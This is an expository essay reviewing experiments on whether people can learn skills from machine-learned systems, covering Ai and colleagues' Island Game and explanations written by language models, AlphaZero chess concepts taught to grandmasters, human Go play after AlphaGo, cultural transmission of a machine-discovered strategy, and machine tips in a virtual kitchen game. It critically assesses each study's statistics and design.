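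This is a demanding test, because people can learn a lot from examples on their own. An effect of zero means that the explanation added nothing to self-study, though people may still have learned from the examples. According to Ai and colleagues, some of the same researchers had reported the first positive result in 2018, on a simple classification task. They then studied games and found that explanations can also do harm.

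### Limits on a useful explanation

Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation has to fall within what they call a cognitive window, an idea close to Michie's human window. The window is set by how complex a rule people can learn and how much effort they can spend applying it. They present both limits as conjectures.

The limit on learning treats a person as someone who searches through possible rules. Suppose a rule has *n* clauses, each of which follows one of *m* patterns and contains at most *j* conditions, and that the conditions draw on *p* basic notions, such as "make a move". The number of possible rules is then

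$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the game that Ai and colleagues studied, *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are about a thousand rules with two clauses, a million with four, and 34 billion with seven. The first condition is that the explanatory effect is negative if there are more possible rules than a given group of people can search.

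The limit on applying a rule depends on a count of symbols. In noughts and crosses, Ai and colleagues write a position as the label "board" followed by the contents of the nine squares, which makes 10 symbols. Using a rule means keeping several such items in mind, and their symbols are added together. For example, to work out one legal move, a player first holds in mind the word "move", the current position and a blank for the result, which makes 12 symbols. She then fills in the blank with the new position, and this second version adds another 21. Recognising that she has an answer adds 1, so the total is 34.

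The second condition is that applying the machine's rule must take less effort than solving the problem knowing only which moves are legal and what counts as a win. Otherwise, the explanatory effect is zero or negative.

Both limits are rough. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through written rules, much as their programs do. The symbol count also treats a noughts-and-crosses board as ten separate things to remember, although most adults can take it in at a glance. The idea is still useful because an experiment could contradict its predictions.

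### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first tried to teach people ordinary noughts and crosses. They tested undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers think many adults already played too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

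The researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Two players take turns to claim nine territories, three on each of three islands, and each territory carries one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations match the lines of noughts and crosses exactly, but few people are likely to notice.

A program called MIPlain learned to win a game by playing it. It started with the rules of the game and the notion of a "pair", where a player holds two places of a winning combination and the third is free. It produced one rule for each kind of winning position, and the researchers turned these rules into English sentences and pictures, making some adjustments by hand.

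Each participant first chose a move in 15 positions, five for each kind of win. In training, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. Half of the participants also saw an explanation of why the right move worked and why the wrong one failed. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15 positions. Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the 58 whose starting scores were close to average, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

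| Position | Rule in the explanation | Result of explaining it |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a winning combination | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Leave yourself with two pairs and your opponent with none | Higher scores than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you have a win in two moves | Scores fell after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

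The *p* values indicate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, so small values are better evidence that an effect exists, but they don't measure its size. Since the researchers compared three kinds of position, a cautious statistician would require a value below about 0.017 for each. Only the harm meets that threshold. The experiment is often useful as an example of successful machine teaching, but its evidence that explanations can hurt is somewhat stronger than its evidence that they can help.

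Ai and colleagues believe that the explanation of three-move wins did harm because people learned only part of it. This is plausible, since a player who remembers "make a pair" but forgets what has to follow will make pairs that don't lead to a win, and she may have done better by thinking the position through. The researchers asked some of the people to describe the strategy behind six of their moves, to see what they had understood. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met the researchers' standard for a good answer.

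Ai and colleagues also used the same answers to estimate the limit on learning. They concluded that the online workers could handle rules of about two clauses, and a group of German university students about four. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, so it lies outside the window for both groups. But the researchers seem to have set these limits after seeing how people in the same experiment performed, so the result fits the first condition without really testing it. To test it, they would need to estimate the limits in one group and then predict the results of another.

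The second condition led to a clearer prediction. Finding a one-move win takes as much effort with the machine's rule as without it, so an explanation should not help, and no benefit appeared. This is weak support, because a comparison between groups of 29 can easily miss a modest difference, and few people need an explanation of why they should take an immediate win.

The results from the University of Bamberg students add little evidence. Thirteen students took part, and after exclusions and dropouts the researchers compared seven who had explanations with two who did not.

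On two-move wins, where explanations seemed to help the online workers, only 2 of the 37 descriptions from workers who had seen explanations were good. Their knowledge may have been tacit, meaning that they had learned to play these positions but couldn't state the rule, even though they had read it a little earlier. They may also have put little effort into typing an answer for a small fee.

### Teaching in smaller steps

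If long rules overwhelm people, a teacher could break them up. Ai and colleagues tried this in a 2022 study by teaching people to sort. Participants had to order pictures of fruit by their hidden weights, using a balance that compared two at a time. Merge sort does this efficiently by repeatedly merging two rows that are already sorted. The researchers tested whether people would sort better if they learned merging first, and whether explanations of merging would help.

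The researchers recruited 124 people online and assigned them at random to four groups. They analysed the 79 who had scored near the average on a reasoning test, about 20 from each group. People who learned merging before sorting did better on the final sorting test than those who learned sorting first (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting. This agrees with the cognitive window. The machine's rule for merging was already as simple as any solution, so applying it saved no effort.

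The result for teaching order is encouraging, but the sorting test came last for everyone, so people who had learned merging first had practised sorting more recently than the others. That may explain some of their advantage.

The researchers also compared people's choices on the balance with known sorting methods. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that looked like merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test. Among those given explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5%. These shares are small, but they don't suggest that explaining the merging step led people to merge sort.

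### Explanations written by language models

In all these studies, a person had to prepare the wording. Doing this for every new subject would be slow and expensive. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write fluent explanations of almost anything. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn from these explanations.

The skill was finding a fault with as few tests as possible. A learner sees an electrical circuit with a light bulb that should be on and several gates, one of which is broken. She can connect extra power at one of the marked test points. If the bulb lights up, the fault is among the gates whose current reaches the bulb only through that point. Otherwise, it is elsewhere. A good test rules out about half of the suspect gates whether or not the bulb lights up. The potter used the same strategy when she tried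 setting 500 first.

The researchers scored each choice by how much a learner could expect to find out from it. If *p* is the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups, the expected information, in bits, is

$$H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven yields about 0.54 bits. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each circuit scored 1 and a useless one scored 0.

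A program first learned the strategy as a set of short logical rules. Two language models that specialise in computer code then described the rules in English, and a third model turned their descriptions into a single explanation. Three models, including two that had also written explanations, scored the results. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

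The judges were impressed by this method. Ai and colleagues had them compare it with the hand-written templates from the Island Game and sorting studies. In both cases, they rated the language models' versions higher and criticised the templates for offering too little context and depth.

For the human trial, the researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Forty studied on their own with feedback on their answers, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone trained on circuits, then answered five questions about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a network of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions tested whether people could apply the strategy to new, related problems.

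On average, neither kind of explanation clearly improved on self-study. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so it is the study's most reliable result.

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done better on their first question. In this group, those who read the experts' explanations scored higher on circuits than those who studied alone (p = 0.046, d = 1.08) and than those who read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038, d = 0.97). Those who read the language models' explanations did no better than those who studied alone (p = 0.75). Here *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 means that the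 average learner who read an expert's explanation outscored about 86% of those who studied alone.

These are large effects, but the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and Ai and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Small groups often produce exaggerated effects when researchers try many ways of dividing them. In the later subdivisions, the experts' texts helped stronger starters who read slowly on lists (d = 1.35 against self-study), while on water pipes the advantage appeared among those who read quickly, and only on the harder questions. That pattern would have been hard to predict, which is a reason for caution, and the study needs to be repeated with more people before teachers rely on it.

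Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' texts may have worked better because they were shorter and simpler. For the third lesson, the expert used three sentences to tell the learner to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used about 300 words, with headings, bullet points and four invented tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". A learner would have had to work out that these were all parts of one simple idea.

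One of the language models' texts also seems to be wrong. After the bulb lights up, a learner should suspect the gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point, and the expert's text correctly groups these gates separately. The language model's text for the same lesson sorts gates by where their power comes from. It correctly rules out the gates that draw power only from the test point, but it describes the suspects as gates that draw power from the test point and other sources. The true suspects supply power to the test point and draw none from it. The researchers had selected this text as a correct account of the strategy. If it confused people, the language models' explanations may have failed partly because of this error, and shortening them would not have been enough.

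The judges missed other errors too. One model explained how to choose a test by counting the gates before and after each test point, a method that fails in circuits with branches. The three judges scored this explanation 6, 8 and 9. Language models appear to give high scores to explanations that look thorough, which is a poor guide to whether a person will learn from them. The evidence for this gap between scores and learning is weaker because the judges did not compare the two texts that the learners read. Their comparison with hand-written templates came from the earlier games and sorting tasks. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write better lessons, but finding out would require another trial with human learners, not more scores from language models.

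### From short rules to neural networks

Each of these experiments avoided the hardest part of explaining a self-taught network, because the machine's knowledge was already a few lines of logic in terms that people understand, such as pairs or groups of gates. The researchers could read the rule, translate it into English and compare the translation with the original. AlphaGo Zero has no short rule to translate or check a translation against, because its skill lies in a network's parameters and a new search for every move.

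The cognitive window does not yet apply to such a system either. Both limits depend on counting the clauses and symbols in a written rule, and nobody knows how to do that for a skill that a network stores as numbers. Researchers could extract a simpler rule that imitates the network and measure that, but the simpler rule might leave out whatever makes the network strong.

Besold and Uckelman wrote in 2018 that no method could ensure that a network's internal representations match anything people would recognise, and that claimed matches were accidental or misleading. Their warning about the lack of a guarantee is still fair, but their dismissal of claimed matches looks too strong now that probes have found familiar chess ideas in the early layers of a network.

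The failures may carry over better than the successes. If adults struggle with a seven-clause rule for a children's game, writing out a much longer rule from a network is unlikely to help them. But the learners in these experiments were mostly online workers with no special interest in the subject, and Ai and colleagues kept the Island Game session to about an hour. Roycroft studied his chess ending for months, and chick sexers take about two months to become reasonably accurate. A motivated expert with that much time might learn rules far outside the window of someone doing a short online task.

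The experiments also show little about how much people could learn from examples alone, because the groups without explanations studied examples too and often did just as well. A self-taught network can produce examples of its skill without anyone writing down a rule, and researchers have tried to teach chess grandmasters this way, using positions chosen from AlphaZero's play.

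## What people have learned from self-taught systems

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's positions learned from a program that could not state any rule of its own play. Professional Go players have been learning in much the same way since a strong program became freely available in 2017, though not as part of an experiment. More than a thousand online volunteers have taken part in a study using a game that a small program had taught itself to play. People seem to have improved in all three cases, but it takes some work to establish what they learned and whether the machine taught it.

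### Finding ideas that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues posted their chess study in 2023 and published the full account in 2025. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides chess knowledge into what only machines have, what only people have and what both share. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found many familiar human ideas in the program's network, which had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted the ideas that only the machine had, but they could not train probes to look for them, because training one requires labelled examples of the idea it detects.

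The researchers started from positions in AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program chose different moves. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the other. It had gained its extra knowledge late in training, so that knowledge was probably advanced.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and many that it rejects. The researchers ran the positions along both kinds of line through the network and recorded the numbers that a layer put out, 16,384 of them in each of the two layers they chose. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, with one weight per number, that gives a higher weighted total at every step of the preferred line than at the same step of a rejected one:

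$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's numbers at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines. The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small sets most of the weights to zero, so the list uses only a few of the network's numbers. The preferred line must score higher by some margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy the inequality. Schut and colleagues call such a list of weights a concept. Geometrically, it is a direction, and the positions in AlphaZero's preferred line lie further along it than those in the rejected line. Some plans work by keeping something low, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality.

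Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were 2, 5 and 1 after AlphaZero's preferred move and 2, 3 and 4 after a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would fit, making the concept "more of whatever the second number measures". But the weights (0, 0, −1), or "less of whatever the third number measures", would fit too. With 16,384 numbers, far too many sets of weights fit a single comparison. The researchers therefore added comparisons with rejected lines that branch off a move or more later, to rule some out.

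Many of the remaining candidates matched ideas that players already have, or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To check that another program could learn a concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned faster than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of the chosen positions, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

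Students that had trained on the chosen positions also did better on random positions than students that had trained on random ones. This is a little awkward because it suggests that the chosen positions were good chess lessons in general, not only lessons in one idea.

The researchers also filtered for novelty. They passed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and counted the independent directions in which its numbers varied. In one layer they found 7,857 directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions, *k*, taken from each set of games:

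$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\lVert v - U_h\beta\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\lVert v - U_a\gamma\rVert^2$$

*U*ₕ holds the directions from human games and *U*ₐ those from AlphaZero's, while β and γ are the weights that best combine each set to approximate the concept. Both terms measure the error that remains, so a positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games approximate the concept more closely. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

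This measures novelty against the games people have played, which don't fully reflect what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea and still avoid it because it takes too much calculation in a timed game.

### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. The players then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a position belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and last tests.

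| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they found 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. (The researchers give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16.)

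The design meets two requirements of the delivery driver's test, since the final positions were new and the players had no help from the program. But it has no equivalent of the similar driver who worked without the app. The published account describes no players who took both tests without the lesson in between, so it is hard to know how much the four would have improved without it. The second set of positions may have been easier by chance, a real possibility with only four positions per concept in each test.

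The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts, which is to look for strange moves, as anyone would after seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who search for hidden ideas all the time. That may be so, but they could have tested it. They had already compared their student programs with others trained on random positions, and they could also have shown some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, the extracted concepts would have contributed nothing, though the players would still have learned something from the machine, perhaps something useful.

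The statistics are also weaker than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero. But scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. Any set of gains that fits those counts has a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero. If scores on the 10 concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about one time in nine. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

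More recent chess experiments have included comparison groups, though with easier material. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) is about teaching forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Learners practise with recommended moves that come with a useful explanation, no explanation, or a "placebic" one, which looks like an explanation but gives the learner nothing to use, and then take a test. This design can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of just receiving one.

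In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), people solve puzzles with no guidance, with a strategy written by a human, and with a strategy written by a language model. The sets of puzzles rotate among these conditions so that an easy set cannot favour one of them. The guidance stays on the screen while people solve each puzzle, so the experiment measures how much the advice helps while they can see it. To find out what they had learned, someone would have to test them without it.

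### Did they learn concepts or calculate better?

In one position from the grandmaster study, the grandmaster who saw it chose to move White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which encourages Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then brings it back to e3. The pawn move weakens the defences around Black's king, though White's gain looks small at first. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

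Players have long known that provoking a weakness can be useful. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses this example to question what the grandmasters learned. It argues that strong players often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the sequence. If so, the grandmasters were limited by their ability to calculate, which four examples could not have improved.

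But this objection makes the improvement harder to explain. On the concept behind the bishop move, a grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 after the lesson. If that was not luck, the examples may have taught him which lines to calculate further. A player who normally stops looking at a line once the queen is gone might learn to look two moves further. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people and AlphaZero may differ less in the ideas they have than in when they consider an idea relevant, and that human players rule some ideas out too early.

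The scoring makes this difficult to settle. A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could score a point by guessing the move without understanding the plan. That move is also best for someone who will go on to play like AlphaZero, and a grandmaster who cannot see how to continue may be right to turn it down. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies this second problem in computer advice, using 20 players recruited through local chess clubs to compare advice that assumes perfect play afterwards with advice that does not.

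The Lichess post also names the four players, including Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. He had co-written the earlier study of AlphaZero with McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the players already knew the program's chess well.

### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more players and games than the grandmaster study. In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A free program of the same general kind had come out early that year, so professionals could study with one at home.

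*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess, summarises research showing that Go players improved after a free Go program appeared. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves, which had been fairly stable, rose by over half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years before levelling off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Two points is a small gain for a single move, but such gains can add up because a player often makes a hundred or more moves in a game.

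Go players may have improved around 2017 simply because they were working harder, after Lee Sedol's defeat brought the game a great deal of attention. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked at Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. The soldiers did not improve significantly on their earlier play, while players with access did. This is good evidence that the programs mattered, although the soldiers may also have had less practice and fewer strong opponents. Soldiers who served before 2017 would make a useful comparison, because they faced the same disruption when nobody had such a program.

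Researchers usually grade a move by using a strong program to estimate how much it changes the player's chance of winning, so a player who copies the moves the program rates highest will get good marks almost automatically. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research in which a program similar to AlphaGo Zero replayed 300 years of human games. Its choices matched the human moves more and more often, with a steep rise after 2017, and the study suggests that people have been copying its solutions. Copying would make players stronger, because the program is better than they are, but it would not show that they could judge a position the program had never shown them.

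Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur. According to David Silver in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, professionals now study the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero invented, and these have become the norm in top-level Go. A player who has memorised one can use it without the machine, but she may be lost once her opponent departs from the sequence.

Some evidence suggests that players have done more than memorise. *Computers and chess masters* reports another study by Shin and colleagues, which found that more novel play was associated with better decisions after the new programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* also cites their finding that games from 2018 to 2021 showed a remarkable increase in new openings, as well as better moves. Players could not have memorised these moves from earlier human games, but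 they could have found them on a computer before playing, so a move that is new to human Go may not be the player's own idea.

The middle of the game would be a better place to look for improved judgement, because by then players have almost always reached a position new to both. Experimenters could also test professionals on new positions without a computer, as Schut and colleagues did in chess, and compare those who had trained with a program with those who had not. It seems reasonable to conclude that the programs improved human Go, but without such evidence we cannot say how much of the improvement was in understanding.

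Whatever people have learned from self-taught systems, they still play Go far worse than the machines do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185. Taken literally, that difference means the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### Passing a machine's strategy on

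The Go record cannot show what players would have discovered without the programs. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that could. The experiment also tested whether people would preserve a machine's strategy once they no longer had access to the machine.

Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and a player had ten moves to collect as many points as possible. Someone who always took the best link on offer could make up to 2,000 points, by taking a 200-point link every time. The 400-point links lay in a part of the network that a player could reach only by accepting at least three losses of 50. A player who took three losses and then seven of the big rewards would score

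$$7 \times 400 - 3 \times 50 = 2650$$

A small neural network learned this game by trial and error. Like the people, it could see the next links but not the whole network, and at first it also settled on taking the best link available. After about five minutes of training on 1,000 networks, it was taking the losses first. People in the first generation got through six networks in the same time. They were also unwilling to experiment. Their odds of trying a path with three losses were about 30% of what random moves would have given.

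The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were trained machines, and all later players were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. They watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the same network themselves. After doing this on four networks, they played four new ones alone, and the next generation learned from these games.

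None of the 195 people in the first generation found the best strategy. In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 found it in the fourth generation, and four others then learned it. In each of the 15 mixed populations, somebody learned it from the machines. People in 9 of those populations were still using it in the last generation, but the other 6 had lost it.

Over the four later generations, players in the mixed populations scored about 309 points more per network than players in the all-human ones. The advantage fell from 405 points among players who could learn directly from a machine to 229 points in the last generation. The margins of error overlap, so the decline may be due to chance, but it is consistent with six populations losing the strategy.

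The researchers also asked players to describe their strategy in writing, and did not pass these descriptions on to anyone. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the all-human populations did, except in the one that had found the strategy. Many people could therefore describe a strategy they had only watched, whereas hardly any of the online workers in the Island Game could state the rule for two-move wins even after reading it. This may be because "take the losses first" is a very short rule.

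Brinkmann and colleagues used pilot studies to find a suitable task. People discovered the simple strategies without help and could not learn those that needed long, exact sequences of moves, so the researchers chose a game between these extremes. They also discarded the roughly 9% of networks in which taking the best available link scored higher than the strategy of accepting losses. Because of this selection, the experiment can show that people easily retain some machine discoveries that they rarely make themselves, but not how common such discoveries are. It also doesn't show that the strategy was beyond human reach. Sessions typically lasted about 14 minutes, and someone with a few hours and a way to take notes might well have found it.

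Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last among people:

1. People are unlikely to find it by themselves. Otherwise the machine adds nothing.
2. People can learn it and pass it on.
3. People can see that it works better, so they choose to learn it.

The last condition mattered a lot in the experiment. Players could see the average scores of their five candidate teachers, and 86.7% picked the one with the highest. In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% chose a machine. In an earlier version of the work, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) simulated learners who picked a teacher at random. Machines then no longer helped a population adopt a strategy that was hard to discover. Simulations in the later version gave a similar result when rewards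 were so noisy that learners could not tell who was doing well.

Unlike games, most work has no score to show which methods are better. If a delivery driver gets home an hour early, a colleague cannot easily tell whether the driver had a better route or lighter traffic. Drivers might therefore stop using a good machine-made route, even though anyone at the depot could have learned it.

### Undiscovered, or beyond understanding?

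When neural networks first identified patients' sex from photographs of the retina, nobody knew whether people had just not discovered how to do it or whether no human concept fit the skill. Researchers later found visible differences and trained people to use them, much as Biederman and Shiffrar had done for sexing day-old chicks.

This approach does not require anyone to explain the network. The network's success shows that the photographs contain something worth looking for, and researchers can then test visible differences on new photographs until some hold up. These may not be the differences the network relies on, and people who use them may never be as accurate as the network, but they would have a skill they can use without it. Sex is a convenient test case because the patient's record supplies the right answer, but for the same reason doctors have little use for the skill.

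The strategy in the network game was also one that people could discover, since one person did. The same is probably true of much of what Go players have learned from programs. Human moves had been getting closer to the program's choices for centuries before it existed, which suggests that people were slowly finding some of the same things on their own. Brinkmann and colleagues note that recent changes in opening play seem less alien given this history. But no human player can carry out a search as large as AlphaGo Zero's, however many corner sequences she studies.

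At the other end of the scale, Brinkmann and colleagues classify AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of something people can neither learn nor preserve. Its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions about proteins, but they may do so later, and Brinkmann and colleagues give that possibility too little weight. A poultry farmer in 1925 could have said that people were unable to learn to sex newly hatched chicks, a skill that people did later learn.

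AlphaZero's chess concepts are the hardest to classify as understandable or not. Schut and colleagues try to describe a few of them, for instance as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to use something they had no name for. Scores did not rise on 5 of the 13 concepts, but with only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, this is weak evidence that a grandmaster could not learn them. The filters showed that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept, but a concept that no person can understand could pass that test just as easily.

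None of these studies found a skill that people clearly could not learn, but they were unlikely to find one. Brinkmann and colleagues dropped the strategies that people could not learn in the pilots, and Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. The discarded material might be a better place to look for such skills, although much of it will be chess that every strong player already knows.

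## The productivity case for machine teaching

Playing better Go doesn't make anyone more productive at work. To show that people would get more done by taking up the methods of self-taught systems, someone has to argue from ordinary jobs. The argument needs four premises:

1. In some work, a machine has found a method that beats the best human practice.
2. People can carry out this method, because they learn it or because they follow the machine's directions.
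3. It is better for people to do this work than for the machine, because the work is physical, because the law or liability requires a person, or because a person costs less.
4. The gain is larger than the cost of training people and of any mistakes the method causes.

If all four premises hold for the same job, teaching the method to people raises productivity. Meeting all four is difficult because they can conflict. A machine that beats everyone at a job can often do the job itself, so its owner has no reason to teach anyone. Most studies also test only one or two of the premises, each in a different kind of work.

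### A kitchen that loses its chef

In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) come closest to testing whether a machine can find a better method that people can then use. They built a game in which the player manages a virtual kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each burger requires chopping the meat, cooking it and plating it, in that order. The chef cooks fast and plates slowly, the server does the reverse, and the sous-chef is average at everything. The player assigns the tasks, and sometimes the best choice is to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up.

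In the harder version, people play two rounds with a full staff. Then the chef leaves, and they play four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server. The best possible time is now 34 steps, and a player can reach it only if the server cooks two of the four burgers. This is hard to discover because players learned in the first two rounds never to let the server cook.

A small neural network learned to run the kitchen by trial and error, so it counts as a self-taught system. The researchers didn't try to explain the whole network. They recorded how 172 people played the harder version without advice, and then searched for the one short rule that would have helped such players most. Their program gave each candidate tip, ρ, a value:

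$$\text{value}(\rho) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{games}}\ \sum_{\text{steps}} Q(s,\, a_{\rho})$$

Here *k* is the number of recorded games and *s* is the situation at a given step. The action *a*ᵨ is what the tip recommends in that situation or, if the tip doesn't apply, what the player did. *Q* is the score a player would get by taking that action and then playing perfectly, with one point lost for every step. The program evaluates each candidate tip on the recorded games and keeps the one with the best average. For the kitchen without a chef, it chose "Server should cook twice".

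The researchers then randomly assigned 1,011 new players to four groups and showed three of the groups a tip once the chef had left.

| Tip | Where it came from | Players who reached 34 steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Server should cook twice | The program's search | 19% |
| Server should cook once | The most popular choice among people who had played the game | Under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | A simpler program that copied frequent actions in perfect play | Under 1% |
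| None | | Under 1% |

Players with the program's tip did as well in their first round without the chef as players with no tip did in their fourth. The advantage was smaller in the easier version, where the chef stays. In that version, 35% of players with the program's tip reached the best possible time, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

The machine's advice therefore beat that of experienced players, who had seen that the server should cook but got the number wrong. Even the best of them chose the same wrong tip. But these players had only played a few rounds of an online game, and the first premise is about the best human practice. A real manager who ran the same short-staffed kitchen for a month might well find the 34-step plan, so the experiment supports the premise only for people who are new to a problem.

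It also falls short of the delivery driver's test, in which the app is off and the round is new, because the tip stayed on the screen and every round without the chef was the same puzzle. The best sign of learning is that players with the program's tip came to follow the rule "Server should chop once" more than the others did. The rule is part of the perfect plan, but the researchers never showed it to anyone, so these players seem to have worked out some of the plan for themselves.

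### Workers who depart from the advice

At first, most players ignored the program's tip. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds, but the wrong tip from other players remained more popular because it matched people's intuitions. An earlier draft, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), quotes one player who at first ignored the advice because the server was so slow, then got into trouble, tried it and "came out ahead". Another tried it in two rounds, did badly and gave up.

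Superhuman methods can be hard to spread because the further a method is from what people already do, the more they could gain from it, but the more likely they are to think it is a mistake. Some Go players thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake when they saw it.

An employer might pay people to follow the advice. Bastani and colleagues tried this in a follow-up with 1,496 players, paying some of them to follow the tip in the first two rounds after the chef left. In the last round, when these players were no longer paid for it, their compliance was 18% higher than among players who had only seen the tip, but they finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Combining payment with a message that high-performing players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and hardly changed performance.

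The likely reason is that the tip is only one part of a plan. When the server cooks twice, the sous-chef is free to plate later, and a player who follows the tip but doesn't then have the sous-chef plate gains little. The program's search doesn't account for this problem, because *Q* assumes perfect play after the tip. So a worker who ignores a direction may be stubborn, or she may have correctly judged that she can't carry out the rest of the plan.

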